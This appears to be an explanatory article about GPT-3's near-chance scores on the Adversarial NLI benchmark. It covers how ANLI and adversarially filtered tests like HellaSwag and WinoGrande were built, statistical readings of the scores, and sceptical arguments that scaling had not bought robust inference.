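# GPT-3's weak results on adversarially built benchmarks and the case against scaling

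## Inference tests, adversarial construction and few-shot prompting

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers use it to measure how well computer systems understand language. In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI presented GPT-3, then the largest language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported good results on many tasks but a conspicuous weakness on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of inference problems that people wrote to defeat earlier language models. GPT-3's score on ANLI was close to random guessing.

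Scaling sceptics already doubted that more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and computation would be enough to produce general reasoning. They could cite GPT-3's ANLI result as evidence that a much larger model still lacked robust inference, the ability to draw the right conclusion for reasons that still hold when wording, topic or surface cues change. Other readers blamed the way OpenAI had prompted the model, thought scores were starting to rise with model size, or questioned what adversarial benchmarks measure.

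### The inference task

An NLI item has two parts. The context, or premise, is a sentence or short passage that the reader takes as true, such as "Marta took the last train to Porto on Friday night." The hypothesis is a statement to judge against the context.

- *Entailment*: "Marta travelled by rail." If the context is true, this is true as well.
- *Contradiction*: "Marta has never been on a train." Both cannot be true.
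- *Neutral*: "Marta was on her way to see her brother." Perhaps she was, but the context leaves it open.

When the three labels are equally common, random guessing gets 33.3% right, which is the chance level for ANLI. Some datasets merge contradiction and neutral into a single "not entailed" label, raising the chance level to 50%.

Researchers have attached great importance to this modest-looking task. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) give the practical reasons that it is easy to score and that people with no training in linguistics can produce items in bulk. They also give a theoretical reason, taken from the logician Richard Montague, who called entailment "the basic aim of semantics". A system would have to handle negation, number, time, reference and a good deal of common knowledge to label every possible pair correctly.

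### Cues in the wording

By 2018 researchers had reason to distrust the scores on the two largest NLI datasets, SNLI (about 550,000 pairs, with photo captions as premises) and its more varied successor MultiNLI (about 425,000 pairs). For both, paid online workers had read a premise and written one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits that helped give the label away. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, with the premises hidden. It chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI test items and about 53% of MultiNLI's, whereas always guessing the most common label would have scored around 35%. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction. So did "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Workers often wrote a neutral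 hypothesis by adding a purpose or a cause, and an entailed one by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". Some of these habits may come from the worked example in SNLI's instructions, in which two dogs become "animals" and some puppies run "to catch a stick".

These traces of the writers' habits are called annotation artefacts, and other datasets had them too. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that never saw the premise clearly beat always guessing the most common label. Full NLI systems also relied on the cues. One of the best at the time scored 93% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 73% on the rest. Since 73% is still far above chance, the system must have learned more than the cues.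 Researchers couldn't fix the problem just by deleting the easy items. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Researchers still run the hypothesis-only check on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of items about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21% to 29% on it, which is below chance.

### How people wrote ANLI

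In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried a different remedy. If models rely on shallow cues, a person who can watch a model answer should be able to find items where those cues mislead it.

A writer recruited through the Mechanical Turk marketplace sees a context and a required label, worded as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect". The writer types a hypothesis that fits the label, and the target model, which the round is meant to defeat, immediately classifies the pair. The writer then sees the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the required label, the writer tries again with the same context, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it chose another label, the writer stops and adds a note on why the model probably went wrong.

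When the model disagrees with the writer's label, the writer may be mistaken, so two other people label the item. If both agree with the writer, the researchers keep the item. If they split, a third person breaks the tie. Verifiers who agree with each other can overrule the writer's label, and the researchers discard any item on which no agreement emerges. Writers earn a bonus for each verified item that fooled the model.

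One item from the second round shows the whole process. The context defines a melee weapon as one used in hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to a ranged weapon. The writer needed a contradiction and wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The target model labeled it "entailment". The first verifier chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and the third broke the tie in favor of contradiction.

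When a round ended, the researchers trained a stronger model on the enlarged dataset, and the writers then tried to fool that one. The target models were versions of BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version from 2019, whose large variant has 355 million parameters. For rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not rely on the quirks of a single model.

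| Round | Target model | Source of the contexts | Training items | Development items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Short Wikipedia passages | 16,946 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| R2 | RoBERTa copies, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, the fact-checking set FEVER and R1 | New Wikipedia passages | 45,460 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| R3 | RoBERTa copies, trained on all of that plus R2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles, passages from an older NLI test | 100,459 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

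The writers' work became harder as the models improved. In round 1, 18% of their hypotheses fooled the model and passed verification. In rounds 2 and 3, between 8% and 9% did, and the average number of tries per context rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

The development and test sets hold only verified items that the target model got wrong, so the round 1 target model scores exactly zero on the round 1 test set. The RoBERTa copies did a little better on the rounds written against them, because one copy sometimes correctly answered items that another had missed, but their scores of 19% and 20% were well below guessing. The training sets also contain items that the model answered correctly, which nobody verified, and items on which the verifiers overruled the writer. Nie and colleagues balanced the three labels in each test set and took part of it from writers whose work does not appear in the training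 data.

Nie and colleagues also ran the hypothesis-only check on ANLI. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses scored 33%, 29% and 32% on the three test sets, so the old cues no longer helped. The scores rose to 50%, 46% and 43% once the training data included ANLI's own hypotheses, which suggests that ANLI's writers had left cues of their own. Nie and colleagues describe hypothesis-only models trained on ANLI as slightly above chance, which seems generous to the dataset. With the contexts restored, the same kind of model reached 74% on R1 but only 49% and 44% on R2 and R3, where it beat the hypothesis-only model by less than three points. They think the later rounds were so hard that the models of the day could get no further than the cues.

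Williams and colleagues had an expert label all 3,200 development items. Around six in ten require knowledge of outside facts or part-whole relations, or a sense of what is plausible. Numbers matter in 41% of the R1 items and 20% of the R3 items. The drop is probably due partly to the target model having been trained on the earlier rounds and partly to the change of texts, since Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates and the other sources do not.

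ANLI is still used as the harder test. When *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) replaced the raw text of each item with a graph of simple statements, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on ANLI.

### Adversarial filtering

ANLI is an adversarially built benchmark, a test whose items someone wrote or selected because an existing model got them wrong. Adversarial filtering is a way to build such a benchmark without a human adversary. A program removes items that a chosen model answers easily, or replaces wrong answers that the model easily rules out.

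The best-known example is *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a dataset built to test common sense. Each item gives the start of a video caption or of a passage from the how-to site WikiHow, followed by four possible continuations, so random guessing would score about 25%. One continuation is real, and a language model wrote the other three. In one item about driving, a machine-written ending is fluent and on topic but advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds, which any driver would know is wrong.

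The filter starts with a large pool of wrong endings for every item, which GPT, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3 from OpenAI, writes. The program randomly assigns 80% of the items to a training set and 20% to a test set, then trains BERT-Large on the training set to tell real endings from machine-written ones. In the test set, it replaces the wrong endings that BERT spots easily with others from the pool. It repeats the process with a new split and a fresh copy of BERT until BERT's accuracy stops falling. Crowd workers then read the surviving endings, and the researchers replace any machine-written one that a worker finds realistic. People answered 95.6% of the remaining 70,000 items correctly, while BERT-Large scored 47.3% after training on the finished dataset.

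How long such a test stays hard depends a good deal on the quality of the filter. The same group had introduced the method a year earlier in *SWAG* (2018), where the filter used simple classifiers that looked at style. Repeated filtering reduced those classifiers' accuracy from 60% to near chance. BERT appeared soon afterwards and scored over 86%. Zellers and colleagues later found that it could reach 75% when shown only the endings, so the dataset still had the hypothesis-only problem it was designed to avoid.

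An ANLI writer writes each hypothesis while seeing the target model's answers, and the test keeps only the examples that model gets wrong, which pushes its score far below chance. Filtering changes only the wrong answers, leaving the context and the correct answer as they were, and is meant to lower the target model's score towards chance. With both methods, the difficulty is relative to a particular model at a particular date, and whether such a test is fair to later models is disputed.

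### Few-shot prompting and GPT-3

Every model score given so far comes from a system trained on labelled examples of the task. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which researchers continue training a model that has already learned from general text. They train it on one task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so that its weights (parameters) change to suit that task. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning because it needs a new dataset for every task, and because a large model trained on a narrow dataset may learn the dataset's artefacts, in which case a high score exaggerates what the model can do.

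"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" presented few-shot prompting as an alternative to fine-tuning. The model receives some solved examples as part of its input, followed by an unsolved one, and continues the text. Its weights don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples once the input is gone. One-shot prompting supplies a single solved example, and zero-shot prompting supplies only a description of the task or a question. GPT-3 can read at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which leaves room for between 10 and 100 examples for most tasks.

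For ANLI the prompt gave the context, then the word "Question", then the hypothesis, then "True, False, or Neither?" The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the three possible continuations and counted the most likely one as its answer. They drew the solved examples at random from ANLI's training set and report using 50. The prompt may well have held fewer, because fifty round 1 contexts, at 250 characters or more each, come to more text than fits in 2,048 tokens. By comparison, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had learned from more than 160,000 ANLI items. GPT-3 therefore had far less opportunity to learn the task, but also far less opportunity to learn the writers' habits.

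GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly five hundred times as many as the large RoBERTa. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, on about 300 billion tokens of text. Filtered web pages supplied 60% of the training mix. Most of the rest came from pages linked on the forum Reddit and from two collections of books, with a small share from Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Most steps in that series roughly double or triple the size. The last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion, multiplies it by more than thirteen, so it is difficult to say where in that interval any new ability begins.

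### The scaling hypothesis

OpenAI had a reason to expect something from size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a number that is high when a model predicts the next token badly and low when it predicts well. Loss fell along a smooth curve. When data and training time are not the bottleneck, they found, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters is roughly

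*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

where *N*c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar curves held for the amount of data and of computation.

The scaling hypothesis went much further than the curve. The writer Gwern Branwen set out its strong form in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. On this view, once researchers have a simple design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on enough varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour, including logic and causal reasoning, will emerge as the easiest way to predict well. Branwen attributed a weaker form to the laboratory DeepMind, in which scale matters but people must still invent the right components one by one, and remarked on how unpopular the strong form was.

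The measured curve does not by itself establish the strong hypothesis. A power law of this kind is a fit to the range that someone has measured, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, and it describes average prediction error over ordinary text. It does not show that any given ability, such as telling entailment from mere plausibility, improves at a useful rate. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models and estimated that human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion GPU-hours of training, more than 100,000 years on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes partly to see whether the smooth trend in loss would continue and whether performance on actual language tasks would follow it.

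## What GPT-3 scored in 2020

On most tasks Brown and colleagues tried, scores rose fairly steadily from the smallest of their eight models to the largest. ANLI was an exception. The seven smaller models stayed close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 itself scored well above that in only one of the three rounds. The table below shows its accuracy in percent, with the best fine-tuned scores of the time in the last column.

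| Round | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 73.8 (RoBERTa) |
| R2 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 50.7 (XLNet) |
| R3 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 48.3 (XLNet) |

The fine-tuned scores come from Nie and colleagues. XLNet, a 2019 model with a different design, beat RoBERTa on R2 and R3, probably because the writers were looking for RoBERTa's mistakes in those rounds. Both models had trained on ANLI's own training items as well as older NLI data, and the ANLI items made a large difference. A RoBERTa fine-tuned only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three rounds. GPT-3 scored higher than that on R2 and R3, as random guessing also would.

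Filling the prompt with solved examples, rather than giving none, raised GPT-3's score by 2.2 points on R1 and 5.7 points on R3 but lowered it by 1.4 points on R2.

R3 is the round that later readers argued over. These are the R3 scores for all eight sizes:

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 350 million | 34.0 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
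| 760 million | 33.8 | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 33.4 | 33.9 | 36.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 35.3 | 34.1 | 32.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 34.8 | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| 13 billion | 34.4 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| 175 billion | 34.5 | 35.1 | 40.2 |

On R3, GPT-3's few-shot score is 5.7 points above the 34.5% average of the seven smaller models. Nothing in the smaller models' scores suggests this jump, and the best of them is a mid-sized model. The jump on R1 is smaller, from between 30.9% and 33.5% for the smaller models to 36.8% for GPT-3. On R2 there is no jump, and GPT-3's 34.0% is below the smallest model's 35.7%.

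The smallest model's one-shot and few-shot scores are identical in all three rounds and on many of the other tasks. Two separate runs would be unlikely to match that often, so the 35.0% at the top of the few-shot column may be a one-shot score.

### How far above chance

One way to judge the ANLI scores is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and the best fine-tuned model GPT-3 covered:

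share of the gap closed = (score − chance) / (best score − chance)

On round 3 (R3) of Adversarial NLI, few-shot GPT-3 scored 40.2%, compared with 33.3% for chance and 48.3% for the best fine-tuned model, so it closed 46% of the gap between them (6.9 of 15.0 points). It closed about 9% of the gap on R1 (3.5 of 40.5 points) and about 4% on R2 (0.7 of 17.4 points).

The 46% is less impressive than it sounds because the gap was narrow: the best fine-tuned model got more than half of R3 wrong. GPT-3 covered only about 10% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on R3, and about 5% on R1. Its R3 score was also below the 43% that the hypothesis-only RoBERTa reached after training on ANLI.

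It also matters whether scores this close to chance could be luck. A model that guesses will score a little above or below 33.3% on any particular set of items. The typical size of that wobble is the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, one third, and *n* is the number of items. The standard error is 1.49 percentage points with 1,000 items and 1.36 with 1,200. Roughly one in twenty sets of pure guesses scores more than about two standard errors from chance.

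| Round | Test items | Right answers expected from guessing | GPT-3's right answers, few-shot | Lead over chance, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1,000 | 333 | 368 | 2.3 |
| R2 | 1,000 | 333 | 340 | 0.4 |
| R3 | 1,200 | 400 | about 482 | 5.0 |

A model guessing at random would score as far from chance as GPT-3 did on R3 less than once in a million test sets, so luck does not explain that result. On R2, GPT-3 got about seven more items right than expected from guessing, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

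The result on R1 is less clear. Taken alone, a lead of 2.3 standard errors over chance would pass the usual test of significance. But Brown and colleagues report 72 ANLI scores (three rounds, three ways of prompting, eight model sizes), and one or two of them would still have fallen that far from chance even if every model had been guessing. The high score does belong to the largest model with the most examples, where one would expect a real effect to appear first. None of GPT-3's six zero-shot and one-shot scores is as much as 1.5 standard errors from chance.

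Brown and colleagues give the wrong number of R3 items. Under their graph of R3 scores, they write that the results are for the development set, which they say has 1,500 items, and they estimate a standard deviation of 1.2%. In their full results table, they mark the scores for all three ANLI rounds as test-set scores. According to Nie and colleagues, R3 has 1,200 development items and 1,200 test items, so 1,500 is wrong for either set. The standard deviation formula gives 1.2 points for 1,500 items, which suggests that Brown and colleagues also used the wrong count in their error estimate.

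The scores probably come from the test set. Brown and colleagues' rule was to report test results wherever the test set was public, and they compare GPT-3 with fine-tuned models' test scores. If they used the development set, the 40.2% may be slightly too high, because they also used development sets to choose the number of solved examples. The main conclusion holds either way, since the lead over chance is 5.0 standard errors with 1,200 items and 5.6 with 1,500.

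Brown and colleagues write in their results section that GPT-3 "shows signs of life on Round 3" of ANLI, but in their limitations section they list ANLI among the tasks on which the model does "little better than chance", one-shot or even few-shot. The calculation supports the first description, which concerns a single score. The second is fair to Round 2 and to every one-shot result, and arguably to Round 1. It understates the few-shot score on Round 3, although a model that gets six in ten items wrong has not learned to do the task.

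### Other tests built to be hard

Besides ANLI, the GPT-3 paper included other tests designed to defeat language models, and GPT-3 did far better on some of them. HellaSwag and WinoGrande were both built by adversarial filtering, which *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) distinguishes from the method used to build ANLI. The table lists them with two reading tests and three ordinary sentence-comparison tests.

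| Test | Construction | Chance | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned | Gap closed, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Filtering against BERT-Large | 25 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 | 90% |
| WinoGrande | Filtering with RoBERTa | 50 | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 | 80% |
| DROP (F1) | Adversarial crowdsourcing | – | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Unanswerable questions that look answerable | – | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 | – |
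| RTE | Ordinary | 50 | 63.5 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 92.5 | 45% |
| WiC | Ordinary | 50 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 | none |
| CB | Ordinary | – | 46.4 | 64.3 | 75.6 | 96.9 | – |

GPT-3's scores on the first four tests come from development sets. For RTE, WiC and CB, the few-shot score comes from the hidden test set and the other two scores come from the development set. F1 on the reading tests measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer, so it has no simple chance level.

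On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 79.3% few-shot, 32 points above a fine-tuned BERT-Large, the model the benchmark was designed to be hard for, but still far below people. Few-shot accuracy rose with every increase in model size, starting from 33.5% for the smallest model, and the 760-million-parameter model already beat BERT-Large. The largest model scored 78.9% without any solved examples, so they added almost nothing.

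WinoGrande tests whether a system can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. In one item, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the question is which had less time to get ready for school. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid workers to write such sentences in near-identical pairs, usually with a changed word that reverses the answer. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 of 77,000 passed.

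To filter the questions, the researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of them, set those aside, and used the model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to pick the answer from the numbers alone. A question became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of the classifiers' predictions for it were right. They removed up to 500 of the easiest candidates and repeated the process with new classifiers until few easy questions remained.

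The filter kept about 12,300 questions. One that it removed concerned a monkey that plays with balls and ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting. A system can get this right by matching a positive word to the thing the monkey likes, without otherwise understanding the scene. Unlike HellaSwag's filter, this one only selects questions and doesn't change their wording.

GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande when given at most 50 solved examples. In 2019 the best fine-tuned models had scored 59.4% when trained on about 800 questions and 79.1% when trained on about 41,000. By 2020 the record was 84.6%, and people scored 94.0%. Few-shot scores rose with model size here too, from 51.3% for the smallest of the eight GPT-3 models to 77.7% for the largest.

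The two reading tests are a more mixed case. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes its 96,000 questions as crowdsourced and adversarially created. A system has to find several facts in a passage and then add, count or sort them. One question in the GPT-3 paper asks how long a missionary stayed in New France, and the passage gives only the years he arrived and left.

GPT-3 scored a few-shot F1 of 36.5 on DROP. The best existing system that Dua and colleagues tried scored 32.7, their own model scored 47.0, and human experts scored 96.4. Basic arithmetic was probably not the obstacle, because GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right when Brown and colleagues gave it the sums directly, with solved examples.

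SQuAD 2.0 is only loosely an adversarially built benchmark. It mixes questions that a passage answers with unanswerable questions that people wrote to look answerable. Unlike ANLI's writers, these writers did not see a model's replies, and nobody selected the questions because a particular model had failed on them. GPT-3 scored 69.8, slightly above the best fine-tuned result at the dataset's release and 23 points below the record in 2020.

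GPT-3 had probably seen many of the passages in two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD 2.0, during training. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and their check flagged more than 90% of the items in these tests for overlap. In every overlap they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer. They found no sign that overlap had inflated the ANLI, HellaSwag or WinoGrande scores.

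Filtering against BERT-Large and RoBERTa did not stop GPT-3 from closing most of the gap on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so adversarial construction cannot be the whole reason for its ANLI result. The difference in task could also matter. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, GPT-3 only had to assign a higher probability to one version of a text than to another, whereas on ANLI it had to compare two texts and name the relation between them.

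### Ordinary tests that compare sentences

GPT-3 also did badly on RTE, WiC and CB, three comparison tasks that were not designed to defeat models. They belong to SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. GPT-3 did respectably on SuperGLUE overall, with a few-shot average of 71.8 against 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large. It scored 92.0% on COPA, a SuperGLUE task in which a system picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. That was less than three points below the record.

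GPT-3's worst result was on Word in Context (WiC), where the task is to decide whether a word, such as "outfitter", has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4% on the test set, where random guessing would score 50%. It scored 55.3% on the development set, but the 350-million-parameter model scored 55.0% on the same items, so having five hundred times as many parameters barely improved the score.

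With no examples, all eight models scored exactly zero on WiC. Guessing yes or no at random would get about half the answers right, so the models almost certainly failed to answer in the expected form.

RTE is a two-way NLI test, and GPT-3's 69.0% was close to the 71.7% of a fine-tuned BERT-Large. GPT-3 closed 45% of the gap between chance and the record, almost the same share as on ANLI's third round. Its development scores also followed a similar pattern, with few-shot accuracy varying between 46.9% and 56.3% up to 6.7 billion parameters, then reaching 60.6% at 13 billion and 72.9% at 175 billion. Brown and colleagues write that only the largest model was convincingly better than random on RTE in any setting, which is hard to reconcile with the 62.8% they list for the 13-billion-parameter model with no examples.

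The task in the collection most like ANLI is CB (CommitmentBank), which also has three labels. Its prompt ended with the same question, "true, false, or neither?", and GPT-3 got 75.6% right on the test set, but its performance was uneven across the labels. On a second measure, which weights all labels equally, however rare, GPT-3 scored only 52.0, against 75.7 for the fine-tuned BERT-Large and 93.9 for the record holder.

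## The sceptical view: scale had not bought robust inference

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) was among the first to argue from GPT-3's ANLI and WiC results that few-shot prompting would not improve much with scale. He had experience in machine learning and had written a lot about GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, which he also used to run a Tumblr bot. He criticised the GPT-3 paper in two Tumblr posts in late May 2020, immediately after it came out, and then combined them as "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI.

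The post does not mention ANLI. He complained in it that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, and that Brown and colleagues cared more about benchmark scores than about what new things the model could do. He also doubted that it learned much from the examples in its prompt. On SuperGLUE, one solved example helped and further ones added little. For simple arithmetic the prompt held fifty solved sums, and he asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first forty-nine.

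ANLI came up in the comments, where a reader called dxu argued that the paper mattered for what it implied about still larger models. In reply, nostalgebraist went through the appendix graphs that plot each task's score against model size, and sorted the tasks by the shape of their few-shot curves:

- On ANLI, WiC, at least five of the six reading-comprehension tests and several others, the trend was "mostly flat by the 175B point", and he thought the remaining gap to fine-tuned models was unlikely to close.
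- On CB and two other SuperGLUE tasks, the scores were so noisy that a larger model might help a great deal or not at all.
- On COPA, WinoGrande, many of the translation tasks, arithmetic and tests of filling in missing words, the trend was more encouraging.

Averaged over all tasks, few-shot scores rose slowly with size, but he thought the average hid how differently the tasks behaved. Prediction loss fell smoothly all the way to 175 billion parameters. His case rested on this contrast, since nobody can forecast a task's score from the loss if the score stays flat while the loss falls. He concluded that few-shot results did not show transformers (the network design behind GPT-3, BERT and RoBERTa) to be "very generic reasoners", and that any role for them in human-level AI would need "more effective ways of querying them", such as fine-tuning.

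ANLI fits nostalgebraist's description only loosely. "Mostly flat by the 175B point" suggests a curve that rose and then levelled off, but on R3 only the largest model rose clearly above chance. R2 was flat throughout, and WiC nearly so. When dxu listed R3 among several tasks with a sudden jump, nostalgebraist answered that the movements in the graphs looked like noise to him, though the example he gave was SQuAD 2.0. That answer is hard to accept for R3, because GPT-3's lead over chance is too large to come from random variation in the test items. Random variation in the training run could still have contributed, since the series had only one model of each size. His forecast about the gap to fine-tuning could be right even if the jump was real, but a curve that turns upward at its last point is a poor basis for it.

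He also denied being a sceptic about language models. He compared himself to a dog owner who criticises a badly designed study of whether dogs feel empathy, then finds that everyone thinks he doubts that they do. In his view, even the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had a "very-real-if-noisy understanding" of most of what language benchmarks test, though with some limits, for instance in reasoning about physical objects. He thought fine-tuning brought out that understanding much better than few-shot prompting did, even with small datasets. He therefore accepted that the ANLI curve was flat without concluding that the model was unable to reason about text.

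### His later reviews

In December 2021 nostalgebraist reviewed his own post and wrote that it "holds up well in hindsight". He still thought that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had confused people, and that a 175-billion-parameter model matching BERT was "an underwhelming punchline" and, if anything, an argument against prompting.

He also took back a good deal of what he had said. He had called the GPT-3 paper about the least interesting transformer paper one could imagine in 2020. He now thought this was wrong even as hyperbole, because it is valuable to know what happens after such a large increase in scale, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". He still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but thought he had been too sure of it and had wrongly assumed that everyone agreed. He had also not realised that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting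 as a practical way to use a model, and the commercial release of GPT-3 surprised him. The review does not return to ANLI, so he neither repeated nor withdrew that forecast.

His fullest statement is an unfinished essay that he drafted in July 2021 and published that November, with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it. Signing himself nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, he broke the case for scaling into four claims:

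1. More data and computation will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the level of the true randomness in text.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

He accepted everything except the last claim. The abilities people care about might depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure without a vastly larger test set, so loss could fall smoothly for decades without those abilities appearing. Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2. He thought the evidence for that was weak, and that scale mostly made existing abilities more reliable. He predicted that future models would more easily produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities.

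Much of his 2021 essay concerns how badly prompting measures what a model can do. Few-shot GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller. He concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, or scaling had failed dramatically. On ANLI, GPT-3's few-shot scores were lower in all three rounds than the 57.4%, 48.3% and 43.5% that Nie and colleagues report for a BERT-Large fine-tuned on ANLI and older data. But BERT had far more ANLI items to learn from, so the gap does not show which of his two explanations is right.

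In July he wrote "No one knows" about that choice. By November he had added a note saying this was wrong, because he had since read about P-tuning, a way of learning a prompt from labelled data instead of writing it by hand. P-tuning had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, although he knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

Another of his added notes is more relevant to ANLI. He had argued that language models almost never jump from incompetence to competence, and that GPT-3's arithmetic was the only exception he knew. He then learned of early results from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tasks, in which some scores stayed low and then rose sharply at around 100 billion parameters. If that can happen, scores that are flat up to 13 billion parameters, or even 175 billion, may still rise at the next size.

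### The argument in general form

Other sceptics drew wider conclusions from tests of this kind. The argument that runs through their work has four steps, though none of them sets out all four:

1. Adversarially written items lack the surface cues that give away the answer in older tests.
2. A model that infers should still do well when those cues are gone.
3. Making models more than a hundred times larger left their scores on such items close to chance.
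4. So the gains that larger models had made on older tests came largely from cues.

Nie and colleagues built ANLI on the view that the best models "exploit spurious statistical patterns" instead of learning meaning in the flexible way people do. Because the RoBERTa copies of rounds 2 and 3 scored below chance as a group, the researchers concluded that their writers had found weaknesses general to that class of model, not just quirks of one network. The evidence supports this for several copies of RoBERTa trained on the same data, but applying it to GPT-3 means assuming that the weaknesses carry over to a model with a different design and training.

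The hypothesis-only scores show that ANLI's writers removed the old cues, and GPT-3 saw too few solved examples to learn many new ones. But ANLI is also hard because most of its items require outside knowledge or a sense of what is plausible. A model that is able to infer can still fail an item if it doesn't know a relevant fact.

Linzen (2020) gave the clearest defence of the second step in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* The paper came out weeks before the GPT-3 paper, so it does not discuss GPT-3's scores. Linzen criticised the usual way of testing models, in which researchers fine-tune a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another part of the same dataset. Any accidental pattern in the first part will also hold in the second, so a model that has learned only the pattern still gets a high score.

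In one of his examples, a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction wrongly labels "the man is awake" as contradicting "the man is not sleeping", when the first sentence entails the second. In another, a BERT model with high accuracy on MultiNLI was likely to label "the detective followed the suspect" as entailing "the suspect followed the detective". A person who understands the sentences would rarely make such mistakes, whatever data they had practised on.

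Linzen also connected the problem to scale. T5 scored more than 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, almost level with people, but by his account the two models differed mainly in size and in the amount of text they had learned from. He estimated that T5 had learned from 130 billion words and BERT from 3.3 billion, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. He argued that leaderboards rewarded a kind of progress "at best orthogonal" to human-like generalisation. He did not claim that such models could never generalise as people do, and he noted that BERT becomes more sensitive to word order when researchers add enough training examples that depend on it. His proposed remedies included benchmarks that involve no fine-tuning and favour models that need little instruction. A few weeks later, few-shot GPT-3 did badly on ANLI under roughly those conditions.

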